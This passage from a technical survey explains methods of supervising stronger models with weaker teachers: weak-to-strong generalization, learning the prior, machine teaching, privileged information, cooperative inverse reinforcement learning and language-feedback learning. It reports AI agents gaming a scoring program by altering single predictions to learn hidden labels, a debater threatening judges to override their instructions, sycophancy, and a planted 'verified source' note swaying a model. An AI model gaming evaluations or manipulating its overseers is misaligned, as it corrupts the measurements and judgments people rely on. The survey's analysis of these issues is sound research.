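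Another response is to replace the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "fur" or "pointed ears". People would judge whether the wiring makes sense and use the labels to classify photos. If the part labelled "pointed ears" really detects boats, people relying on it will make mistakes, and the score will fall. A snow detector labelled "husky" would pass that test on the old photos. Only the plausibility rating could catch it, if the people rating it noticed that fur, ears and tail made no difference to the answer. Barnes thought the core difficulty was finding a form that is about as easy to train as an ordinary network and that people can still understand.

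The search also rewards whatever people find plausible, which may include misleading arguments. In a debate, an opponent can expose a bad argument, and short statements leave less room for manipulation. But Barnes worried that a debater might persuade people to ignore their instructions, for example by threatening them with suffering if they chose the other side. She said her team's work had mostly assumed that people would follow the rules.

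A text can also contain conclusions without reasons. The most troublesome example is "copy the output of this big network", which fits the data as well as the network does but leaves people trusting the same unexplained generalisation as before. If copying gave each of the 1,000 correct labels a probability of 0.99, its fit would be about −10. People would have to rate its plausibility below 1 in 40 billion billion to rank it below the third husky text, which would be absurd for a claim that may well be true. The method therefore needs either explanatory texts that predict nearly as well as the network or a rule that excludes texts of this kind.

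People's sense of plausibility may be poor too, especially in unfamiliar sciences. Defenders of the idea reply that no better prior is available, and that people with good reason to trust a network's prior can adopt it.

Barnes said in 2021 that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. Some parts have precedents. Chatbot training routinely uses networks that predict human ratings. Hancock and colleagues' system labelled thousands of sentences using people's stated reasons, but people wrote those reasons themselves and the system didn't search for them. Researchers at OpenAI learned a good deal about telling dog breeds apart by inspecting the inner units of image classifiers. None of this tests the hardest part, which is searching for an explanation of a dataset too large to read and having people judge that explanation as a whole.

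### Weak labels for a strong learner

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach, leaving the learner to generalise. A model trained on enormous amounts of text may already have a good concept of something such as a correct answer, so a teacher with flawed labels might only need to show it which concept to use.

Their teachers were small language models standing in for people. They trained each teacher on correct answers for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. A much larger model learned from those labels. A second copy of the larger model learned from the correct answers instead, to show the best that could be expected. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

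PGR = (learner − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. In one test with images, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the learner 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the learner recovered 7.6/18.3, or about 42%, of the gap. A less capable learner recovered 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%, but it was just 60.7% accurate. A higher PGR therefore does not always mean a better model.

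The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since replaced. Learners outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, by very different margins:

- On 22 language tasks, the largest learners often recovered more than half the gap.
- On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but could recover over 40% when teacher and learner were closer in size.
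- In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to supervising an AI system's behaviour.

On chess, some large learners did worse after training on a much weaker teacher's labels than they had done with no extra training. The PGR does not show this because it compares the learner with its teacher, not with the learner's own performance before this training.

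### Letting the learner trust its own answers

Training on a teacher's labels pushes the learner to copy the teacher's mistakes as well. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the learner for being confident in its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the learner's probabilities move away from a target. For a yes-or-no question, f is the learner's probability of "yes", f_w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the learner's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. During the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest learners and to 0.5 for the others.

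Training on a blend of the teacher's answer and the learner's own rounded answer, with weight α on the learner's, gives the same loss. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the learner gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. At the start, α is 0 and the target is the teacher's 0.3. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training makes the learner slightly more confident in "yes", even though the teacher's probability for it is below 0.5.

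If the learner could round every answer to "yes", it would satisfy the added term without learning anything. Burns and colleagues prevented this by setting the cut-off so that exactly half the answers in each batch became "yes". This method suits datasets where half the correct answers are "yes", but is hard to extend to open-ended writing.

With the smallest teacher and the largest learner, the confidence term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt small learners, which presumably had less knowledge worth trusting. Results on chess improved with a different method, in which each model taught a slightly larger one. When the research group EleutherAI repeated this kind of experiment, only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) offer some theoretical support for the idea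 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They link the learner's advantage to its disagreement with the teacher, and their analysis suggests that more decisive predictions can increase that advantage.

### Which mistakes the learner copies

The kind of mistakes a teacher makes matters as much as how often it makes them. Suppose a teacher mislabels 30% of patients at random. Among a hundred similar patients who all need admission, about 70 labels are still right, so a learner that looks for a pattern will find the correct one. If the teacher instead mislabels every asthmatic, the learner will find the wrong pattern for asthmatics, and more labels from that teacher will reinforce it.

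Burns and colleagues tested this with simple learners on science questions. When they flipped labels at random, the learner became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a teacher that was as accurate as those labels but used a subset of the learner's own features, the learner could copy the teacher's errors and barely improved on it. In another test, they added the teacher's opinion to every question, which made copying trivial, and the learner closed very little of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach with correct labels.

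Large learners in the main experiments copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than small ones did, but this may not hold for human teachers. The learners had no special training in predicting a small language model's mistakes. However, they were trained on vast amounts of human writing, and future models may predict human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues also point out that the learners' training text probably included people answering similar questions. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to draw out.

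Some learners improved at first, then got worse as they absorbed the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised recovery on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment required correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same sequence in a mathematical model of image classifiers with plentiful data. The learner corrected labels early on, but further training could undo the benefit.

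Other theoretical work shows how large the gain can be. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied simple networks in which only the last layer learns. Under certain assumptions, the learner's error shrank as the square of the teacher's, the best possible rate in this setting. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would therefore cut the learner's to about a hundredth.

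Most explanations of how a learner can outperform its teacher assume that the learner has some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on its complexity or early stopping during training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a learner with none of these. In its first example, the learner has too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly, so it can avoid some of the teacher's errors.

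Misleading features, such as the snow in the husky example, make teaching harder. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that one part of the learner's error is no larger than the teacher's when each group, such as huskies on grass, makes up the same share of both models' training data. This doesn't always hold when the shares differ.

### Choosing among flawed teachers

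Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate of several teachers can be the wrong one for a learner to rely on. A learner copies only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The learner's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending only on whether most of the teachers' error falls outside what the learner can represent.

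The learner also can't work out the best choice from the teachers' answers alone. Suppose three doctors put an asthmatic's risk of death at 10%, 12% and 14%. Those answers look the same whether the true risk is 12% or 32%. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same teachers and the same unlabelled data. A model trained on the first teacher's answers does better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. Any method without verified answers must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

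A small number of verified answers can supply the missing information. With five teachers, how to weight them depends on at most four unknown quantities, however large the learner is. The proofs cover learners whose predictions change in proportion to the labels, so they don't apply to ordinary training of a whole language model.

### Newer methods and a newer test

Recent methods try to filter out the teacher's mistakes or ask the teacher for something easier than a label. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which of the weak teacher's labels to trust, and cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when new cases differ from the training data. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answers, and the strong model learns from those comments by self-distillation. A critic may spot a weak step in a solution to a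 problem it cannot solve, but its comments would presumably pass on any systematic blind spot it has.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) targets systematic errors that learners tend to copy, such as sycophancy. The method trains the model to fit its answers to an explicit description of the evaluator, then gives it a description of an ideal evaluator when people start using it. This seems most promising for faults that people can already describe.

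In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a newer pair of small Qwen models on chatbot preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days inventing and testing methods, and their best method recovered 97%.

The agents reached that figure with unlimited access to a scoring program, so they selected their methods using correct answers that would be missing in a real case of superhuman AI. Agents also found ways to cheat, such as changing a single prediction and watching the score to learn the right label. Their best method also worked for checking maths and code, but another helped with maths and failed on code. A third method, which had recovered 78%, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example, much as Dawid and Skene's method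 does for people. On the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it added only 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

AISI still lists the size of the remaining errors, and whether an adversary could exploit them, among the open questions about such methods.

### When people share the same mistake

Learning the prior relies on people to recognise a sensible explanation, while weak-to-strong training relies on the learner's existing concepts. To see the difference with the asthma rule, suppose doctors give an asthmatic a 0.9 probability of being high-risk, and a model trained on the hospital records gives 0.2, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the confidence term sets the target at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225. This target gives little weight to the doctors' correct advice, because the loss treats a confident learner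 the same way whether it is right or wrong. In learning the prior, the doctors could rate the intensive-care explanation as far more plausible than the claim that asthma protects people, even though both would fit the records equally well.

If doctors consistently underrate a danger that the model has learned correctly, the confidence term may preserve the right answer. Without that term, the learner is likely to copy the doctors' error if the error is easy to predict. Learning the prior can also recover the right answer, but only if the data include the outcomes. A true explanation that doctors give a 1-in-1,000 chance starts 6.9 points behind, but enough records can make that up, as the photos did for the snow text.

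Neither method helps when the people and the data are wrong in the same way. Doctors who had learned the asthma rule from the same records would rate the false text as plausible, the text would fit the data, and the doctors' labels would agree with the model's confident answers. Li and Cai's verified answers could expose the mistake, but only if they included asthmatics who went home without intensive care.

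## Can the transfer of knowledge be defined formally?

Suppose a doctor tells a triage model that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the model starts admitting asthmatics. It may have learned what the doctor meant, or it may be admitting only the asthmatics the doctor pointed out, or admitting everybody. A formal definition of knowledge transfer has to settle which of these outcomes count, so it must specify what the teacher knows, what the teacher sends, how the learner interprets it, and what counts as having learned. Researchers have proposed several definitions, each of which fixes some of these four things by assumption.

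### The smallest set of examples

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a teacher who knows a rule that sorts cases into yes and no, and who sends correctly labelled examples. The learner starts with a list of possible rules and crosses out every rule that an example contradicts. It has learned when only the teacher's rule is left. The *teaching dimension* of a list C is the number of examples that its hardest rule needs when the teacher chooses them as well as possible:

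TD(C) = the largest value, over all rules c in C, of the size of the smallest set of examples that fits c and no other rule in C

Suppose a patient is allergic to at most one of ten drugs, and each example names a drug and labels it safe or unsafe. The teacher needs only one example to teach that the patient is allergic to the fourth drug, but needs all ten to teach that the patient has no allergy, because any drug left out might be the unsafe one. The teaching dimension is therefore 10. It would be 1 if the patient were known to be allergic to one of the drugs.

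Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a threshold. In a medical version of the example, a test gives each patient a number between 0 and 1, and everyone at or above 0.4 needs admission. A learner that sees n randomly chosen patients knows only that the threshold lies between the highest-scoring patient sent home and the lowest-scoring one admitted, a gap of about 1/n. A learner that chooses its own questions can ask about the middle of the gap and halve it each time. A teacher who knows the threshold can narrow the gap to 0.001 with just two patients, one at 0.3995 and one at 0.4005.

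| Who chooses the examples | Examples for an error of 0.001 | Examples for an error of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random patients) | About 1,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| The learner | About 10 | About 20 |
| The teacher | 2 | 2 |

Two examples still leave a small range of possible thresholds. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that if the threshold can be any number, no finite set of examples leaves this learner with exactly one rule. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, puts its boundary halfway between the nearest examples on either side, so it would learn a threshold of exactly 0.4 from patients at 0.2 and 0.6.

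Goldman and Kearns also had to rule out secret codes. If teacher and learner had agreed beforehand that patient number 412 stands for a threshold of 0.412, one example would always be enough, whatever its label. They therefore require the examples to work for any learner whose rule fits them. This also excludes ordinary language, a code that both sides know in advance, so the definition doesn't cover a doctor who can say "no allergies" instead of giving nine examples.

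### What the teacher must know about the learner

The teacher in Goldman and Kearns's definition needs to know which rules the learner can choose from, but not what algorithm it uses. Most modern learners settle on a single model by minimising a loss rather than crossing out rules one by one, so their algorithm matters to the teacher.

Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a straight line through zero. Given one example with input x and output y, it estimates the slope as

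slope = xy / (x² + λ)

where λ is a setting that pulls the estimate towards zero, as a precaution against noise. Suppose the true slope is 1 and λ is 1. The honest example x = 1, y = 1 teaches a slope of only 1/2. To get the right answer, the teacher has to exaggerate and send y = 2. But if λ is really 2, the exaggerated example teaches a slope of 2/3, and if it is 0, the slope comes out as 2. An honest teacher could get close in every case by choosing an extreme example. With x = 10 and y = 10, the three learners would estimate 0.99, 0.98 and 1.

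The learner can also make the correction. If it has a λ of 2 but knows that the teacher assumed a λ of 1, it can work out that the teacher meant a slope of 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this could help when people teach a machine as if it were a child. A teacher who is unsure about the learner can ask it to predict a new case and use the answer to adjust the lesson. When learners differ, one set of examples will generally not teach all of them perfectly, even if the teacher knows exactly how each one learns.

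This mathematics does not require the teacher's rule to be true. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who poisons a spam filter's training data solves the same problem as a good teacher, but with a different target. By this definition, a doctor who successfully taught the false asthma rule would have transferred as much as one who corrected it.

The definition also assumes that the teacher starts with a fixed rule in mind. *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes a person labelling web pages about gardening who first includes pages about botanical gardens, then decides that they don't belong. The old labels were correct when the person gave them, but they now teach the wrong concept. The paper recommends labelling botanical gardens as a separate sub-concept, so that the teacher can move the whole group with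 one decision. It defines machine teaching as the study of how to make the *teacher* more productive. This is a different subject from counting examples, although both are called machine teaching.

### Comments that identify the exceptions

The teacher can also give the learner more than a label. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) sets out a theory of privileged information, in which the teacher adds an explanation, comment or comparison to each labelled training case, as good teachers do. The learner has learned if it makes few mistakes on new cases that come without these additions.

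Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of biopsy images. Each old image comes with a pathologist's report, which might describe one type of cell spreading among another. During an operation there is no time to consult a pathologist, so the model has to recognise cancer from the image alone.

They argue that comments can make learning much faster when no available rule is perfect. If some rule sorts every case correctly, the learner's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If even the best rule makes mistakes, the learner's error beyond that of the best rule usually falls only in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring constants, getting within about 0.3 percentage points of the best rule's error takes 320 examples at the first rate and 100,000 at the second.

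Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that the rate is slow because the learner has too much to estimate. When no rule is perfect, the learner has to find the rule and also work out how far each training case is an exception to it, so every new example adds another unknown. A teacher who supplied those unknowns would restore the fast rate.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose rule A is wrong about 10% of patients and rule B is wrong about a different 12%. Because the error rates are so close, a learner that only counts mistakes needs about 2,300 patients before the chance of preferring B falls to 2%. Now suppose a doctor marks every patient whom A gets wrong, for instance because the patient died of an unrelated stroke, and the learner ignores the marked patients. On the rest, A makes no mistakes, while B is still wrong about 12% of all patients. After about 30 patients, the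 chance that B has not yet made a mistake is 2%.

No real doctor can do this exactly, because it requires knowing the best rule's mistakes in advance. The learner has to predict from the comments which cases are exceptions, and it has to learn how to do that as well. In Vapnik and Izmailov's bound, the error on new cases is at most

(how often the comments lead the learner to expect an exception) + (h + h*) / n

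leaving out constants and logarithms. Here h measures the complexity of the possible rules and h* the complexity of the possible ways of reading the comments. The second part shrinks quickly. The first part normally approaches its best value only at the slow rate, so the comments speed up learning only if they make exceptions unusually easy to recognise. Vapnik and Izmailov call it a guess that a really intelligent teacher can write such comments.

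Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, proved that the fast rate carries over under stronger conditions. At least one available way of reading the comments must give the same loss as the best rule on every case, and learning from the cases and comments together must be fast. They constructed an artificial problem, using four points on a line, in which ordinary learning was slow but learning with comments was fast.

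One step in that proof wrongly claimed that the complexities of the rules and of the readings add up. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) found families, each of complexity d, whose combination has complexity 3d. They also proved that, for yes-or-no losses, the combination's complexity is at most about 14 times the sum plus one, so Pechyony and Vapnik's mistake presumably affects the constants more than the rate.

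Another of Sharoni and Sabato's results matters more for teachers. For the standard method, a worst-case guarantee can improve on learning without comments only if the comments are about as simple as the ordinary data, or simpler. Their example is a classifier trained with high-resolution images that will later be given only low-resolution ones. The theory doesn't guarantee that the extra detail will help, even though it seems as if it must. Similarly, there might be a guarantee for a tick in a box marked "unusual case" but not for a full pathology report.

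The theory also treats a comment as one more measurement, so a mark such as "unusual case" has no meaning to the learner until training shows how it relates to the labels. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) places this kind of learning and distillation in a single framework of machines teaching machines. Self-distillation with a language model adds a learner that can already read the comment, which the older theory lacks.

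### Teaching as a shared game

So far the learner has treated the teacher as a source of data. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed a definition, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the person and the machine act together. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values from what they do. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The person's actions therefore advance the task and also give the machine information about the reward. The machine has learned enough when the shared reward is as high as it can be, even if it does not know the person's values exactly.

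In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each and the robot concludes that the person values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51. The person should therefore make one of each, the slightly worse choice on its own, whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

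This example shows why demonstrating a task and teaching it can require different actions. Choosing "one of each" teaches the robot only if it interprets that choice as the person intends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of strategies but do not explain how a particular person and robot would come to share them.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths offered one answer in their 2014 model of *pedagogical reasoning*. Each side reasons about the other. The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and the learner asks which rule would have made the teacher choose this example:

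P(teacher shows example | rule) ∝ P(learner infers rule | example)

P(learner infers rule | example) ∝ P(teacher shows example | rule) × P(rule)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and P(rule) is what the learner believed beforehand.

Suppose the learner considers two rules equally likely. Under the narrow rule, only asthma is dangerous. Under the broad rule, chronic bronchitis is dangerous as well. The doctor points to one high-risk patient, who has asthma. If equal numbers of patients have each disease and the doctor picks at random from those at high risk, the patient will always have asthma under the narrow rule, but only half the time under the broad rule. After this example, the probability of the narrow rule is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%.

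But a doctor who wanted to teach the broad rule would have done better to point to a patient with bronchitis, which would have ruled out the narrow rule. Taking the learner's 67% into account, such a doctor would choose an asthmatic only a quarter of the time. The learner can therefore treat the absence of a bronchitis example as evidence for the narrow rule, which raises its probability to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%. Another round of the same reasoning gives 86%, and further rounds approach 100%.

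Shafto and colleagues tested the model by having people mark points to teach the position of a hidden rectangle. The participants tended to mark opposite corners, as the model predicts.

The extra information is false if the doctor just pointed to the nearest patient. To measure the harm, suppose that admitting patients with bronchitis unnecessarily carries a loss of 1, and sending them home when they are in danger carries a loss of 5. After seeing an asthmatic, a learner that assumes the doctor chose at random gives the broad rule a probability of 33%, and admits patients with bronchitis to be safe. A learner that assumes the doctor chose carefully sends them home. The table gives the average loss over both rules.

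| | Doctor chose the patient in order to teach | Doctor picked a high-risk patient at random |
|---|---|---|
| Learner assumes a careful choice | 0 | 1.25 |
| Learner assumes a random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Milli and Dragan showed in 2019 that such an asymmetry holds more generally. In their analysis, a robot does worse by assuming that a person is teaching when the person is merely acting than by making the opposite mistake. On demonstrations from real people, the literal reading, which treats the person as merely acting, did better even when people were trying to teach, presumably because people don't teach quite as the model assumes. A designer who is unsure how carefully people choose their examples therefore has a reason to make the machine read those examples literally.

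### Feedback in ordinary language

None of these definitions covers comments such as "the second step is wrong". Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) aim to cover them in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner chooses an action, receives a comment, and tries again. Each action also earns a reward, which the learner never sees.

A *hypothesis* is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward for every action and the comments each action would receive. For a film recommender, it might describe a user who likes recent fantasy films. A *verifier* scores, from 0 to 1, how badly a hypothesis conflicts with a comment. Suppose there are three hypotheses about a coin, under which it lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner bets on heads and hears "match". The verifier gives the first hypothesis a 1, because a coin that never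 lands heads could not have matched. It gives the other two a 0, so both remain possible. A richer comment, such as that the coin seems to favour tails, could rule out more.

Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- For any hypothesis, the learner can work out how good each action would be if that hypothesis were true. The true hypothesis must be among those it considers.
- The learner has a verifier.
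- Feedback is *unbiased*, meaning that the true hypothesis conflicts with the comments no more, on average, than any other hypothesis does.

The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how much the comments reveal about the hidden reward. Suppose the learner has tried some actions and read the comments on them. A new action is *independent* of the earlier ones if two hypotheses can agree with all those comments and still predict clearly different rewards for the new action. The dimension is the length of the longest list of actions in which each is independent of those before it. Roughly, it counts how many times a learner that has taken every comment into account could still be surprised by the reward.

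Xu and colleagues work this out for a problem with a hidden sequence of correct steps, where the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. For example, if a treatment plan has 5 steps with 10 options each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible plans.

| Feedback on a plan | Growth with S options and L steps | 10 options, 5 steps | 10 options, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole plan is right | S^L | 100,000 | 10 billion |
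| Position of the first mistake | S × L | 50 | 100 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 | 10 |
| Demonstration of the whole plan | Constant | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates. With only a score, the learner may have to try almost every plan. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can fix the steps one at a time, trying up to ten options for each. With a correction, it doesn't have to search, so the number of options no longer matters. A demonstration gives the answer at once. Xu and colleagues call the position of the first mistake an explanation, but it does not include a reason.

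These results concern a single plan that stays the same across attempts. A learner that copies the demonstrated plan succeeds, even if it could not treat a different patient. Xu and colleagues describe an extension in which the situation changes between attempts, but the figures in the table do not measure how well a lesson carries over to a new situation.

They also prove that comments are never harder to learn from than scores, provided that the verifier can use the comments to tell hypotheses apart at least as well as it could from the differences in their rewards. The framework treats scores, demonstrations and preferences between two actions as special kinds of feedback.

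### What the regret bound guarantees

Xu and colleagues turn the dimension into a guarantee with an algorithm called HELiX. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the comments reasonably well. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and acts as if it were true, so that the next comment either confirms the promise or helps to rule it out. Over T attempts, leaving out constants and minor logarithms,

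regret ≤ T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. With 10,000 attempts, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per attempt. With 100 million attempts, it is 0.01 per attempt.

The bound is much looser than the figures in the table. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T. If we ignore N, the bound is below T only when T is larger than d². For feedback that gives only a score, that takes more than 10 billion attempts, although trying every plan takes at most 100,000. With corrections, it takes more than 25 attempts, although about six are enough to find the plan. If the verifier measures squared errors in a score, the factor T^(3/4) improves to √T, and the bound becomes useful after about 100,000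 attempts.

The dimension can also overstate how hard a problem is. Suppose a comment always names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others. The dimension is infinite because those rewards could be anything, yet the learner needs only one comment. HELiX handles this case because it stops exploring once all its hypotheses agree on the best action. Xu and colleagues leave open how to define a measure that also shows the least feedback a learner needs.

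They tested a version of HELiX on text versions of Battleship and Minesweeper, with feedback from the games instead of a person. Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, since replaced by newer models, wrote several hypotheses, proposed an action for each, and scored every action under every hypothesis. HELiX generally earned more reward than the same model acting on a single line of reasoning. The experiment supports the strategy more than the theorem, because the model judged which hypotheses fitted the feedback, and nobody checked whether the model met the three assumptions.

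### Biased teachers and unmarked messages

The assumption of unbiased feedback allows random mistakes but not systematic ones. If a doctor who learned from the misleading hospital records always says that asthmatics do well, the learner discards the true hypothesis because it conflicts with every remark.

Xu and colleagues show that their guarantee can hold despite small errors, but a consistent false belief is a large error. The learner in their framework also has no data of its own to compare with the remarks, and it starts with no reason to prefer any of its hypotheses. The framework therefore does not address how to weigh advice against learned patterns. Learning the prior at least takes both into account, since it scores an explanation by how plausible people find it and how well it fits the data.

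A teacher's aims are even harder to recover than a teacher's facts. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Suppose a doctor admits every asthmatic. The doctor may want patients to survive and be good at choosing treatments, may want them to die and be consistently bad at bringing that about, or may want nothing and follow a habit. All three accounts predict the same actions, so the learner could not tell them apart even if it knew what the doctor would do in every possible situation.

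Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest account doesn't work either, because some absurd accounts are about as simple as the simplest one that fits. For example, "the doctor wants to do exactly what the doctor does" needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account has to describe both the doctor's aims and characteristic errors.

The learner therefore needs an assumption about people that it cannot get from watching them. In the office-supplies game, the assumption is that the person chooses well, given the robot's strategy. In the experiments on obedience, it is that people give orders for better actions more often than for worse ones. Asking people what they want helps in practice, but speaking is behaviour too, so the learner must still assume that they mostly say what they mean.

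All of these definitions also assume that the learner knows which of its inputs come from the teacher. This holds when labels and comments arrive through a separate channel, but a robot that watches someone cook has to find the cook's deliberate actions in a stream of images, and distinguish adding salt on purpose from knocking over the jar. A keyboard solves part of this problem because the robot can treat every keystroke as a deliberate message, but it would then treat anyone who types as the teacher.

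Language models receive instructions, documents and search results as one stream of text. Developers can mark where each part comes from, but a note from a self-described "verified source" can still lead the model to abandon a correct answer. A model that learns from users' follow-up messages must also distinguish feedback from changes of subject. A theorem about feedback applies only after the messages have been classified correctly.

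The proposals differ in what they leave out.

| Proposal | What counts as having learned | What it takes for granted | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching dimension | Only the teacher's rule remains | The teacher knows the exact rule, and it is on the learner's list | Whether the rule is true, and teaching in words |
| Privileged information | Few mistakes on new cases without comments | The comments make exceptions easy to recognise | What a comment means before training begins |
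| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The highest possible shared reward | The person knows the reward and acts on a shared strategy | How the two come to share that strategy |
| Pedagogical reasoning | A high probability for the teacher's rule | Each side predicts the other correctly | Careless or mistaken teachers |
| Language feedback | Little reward lost over many attempts | A verifier that understands the comments, and unbiased feedback | How the learner came to understand language, and how to weigh comments against data |
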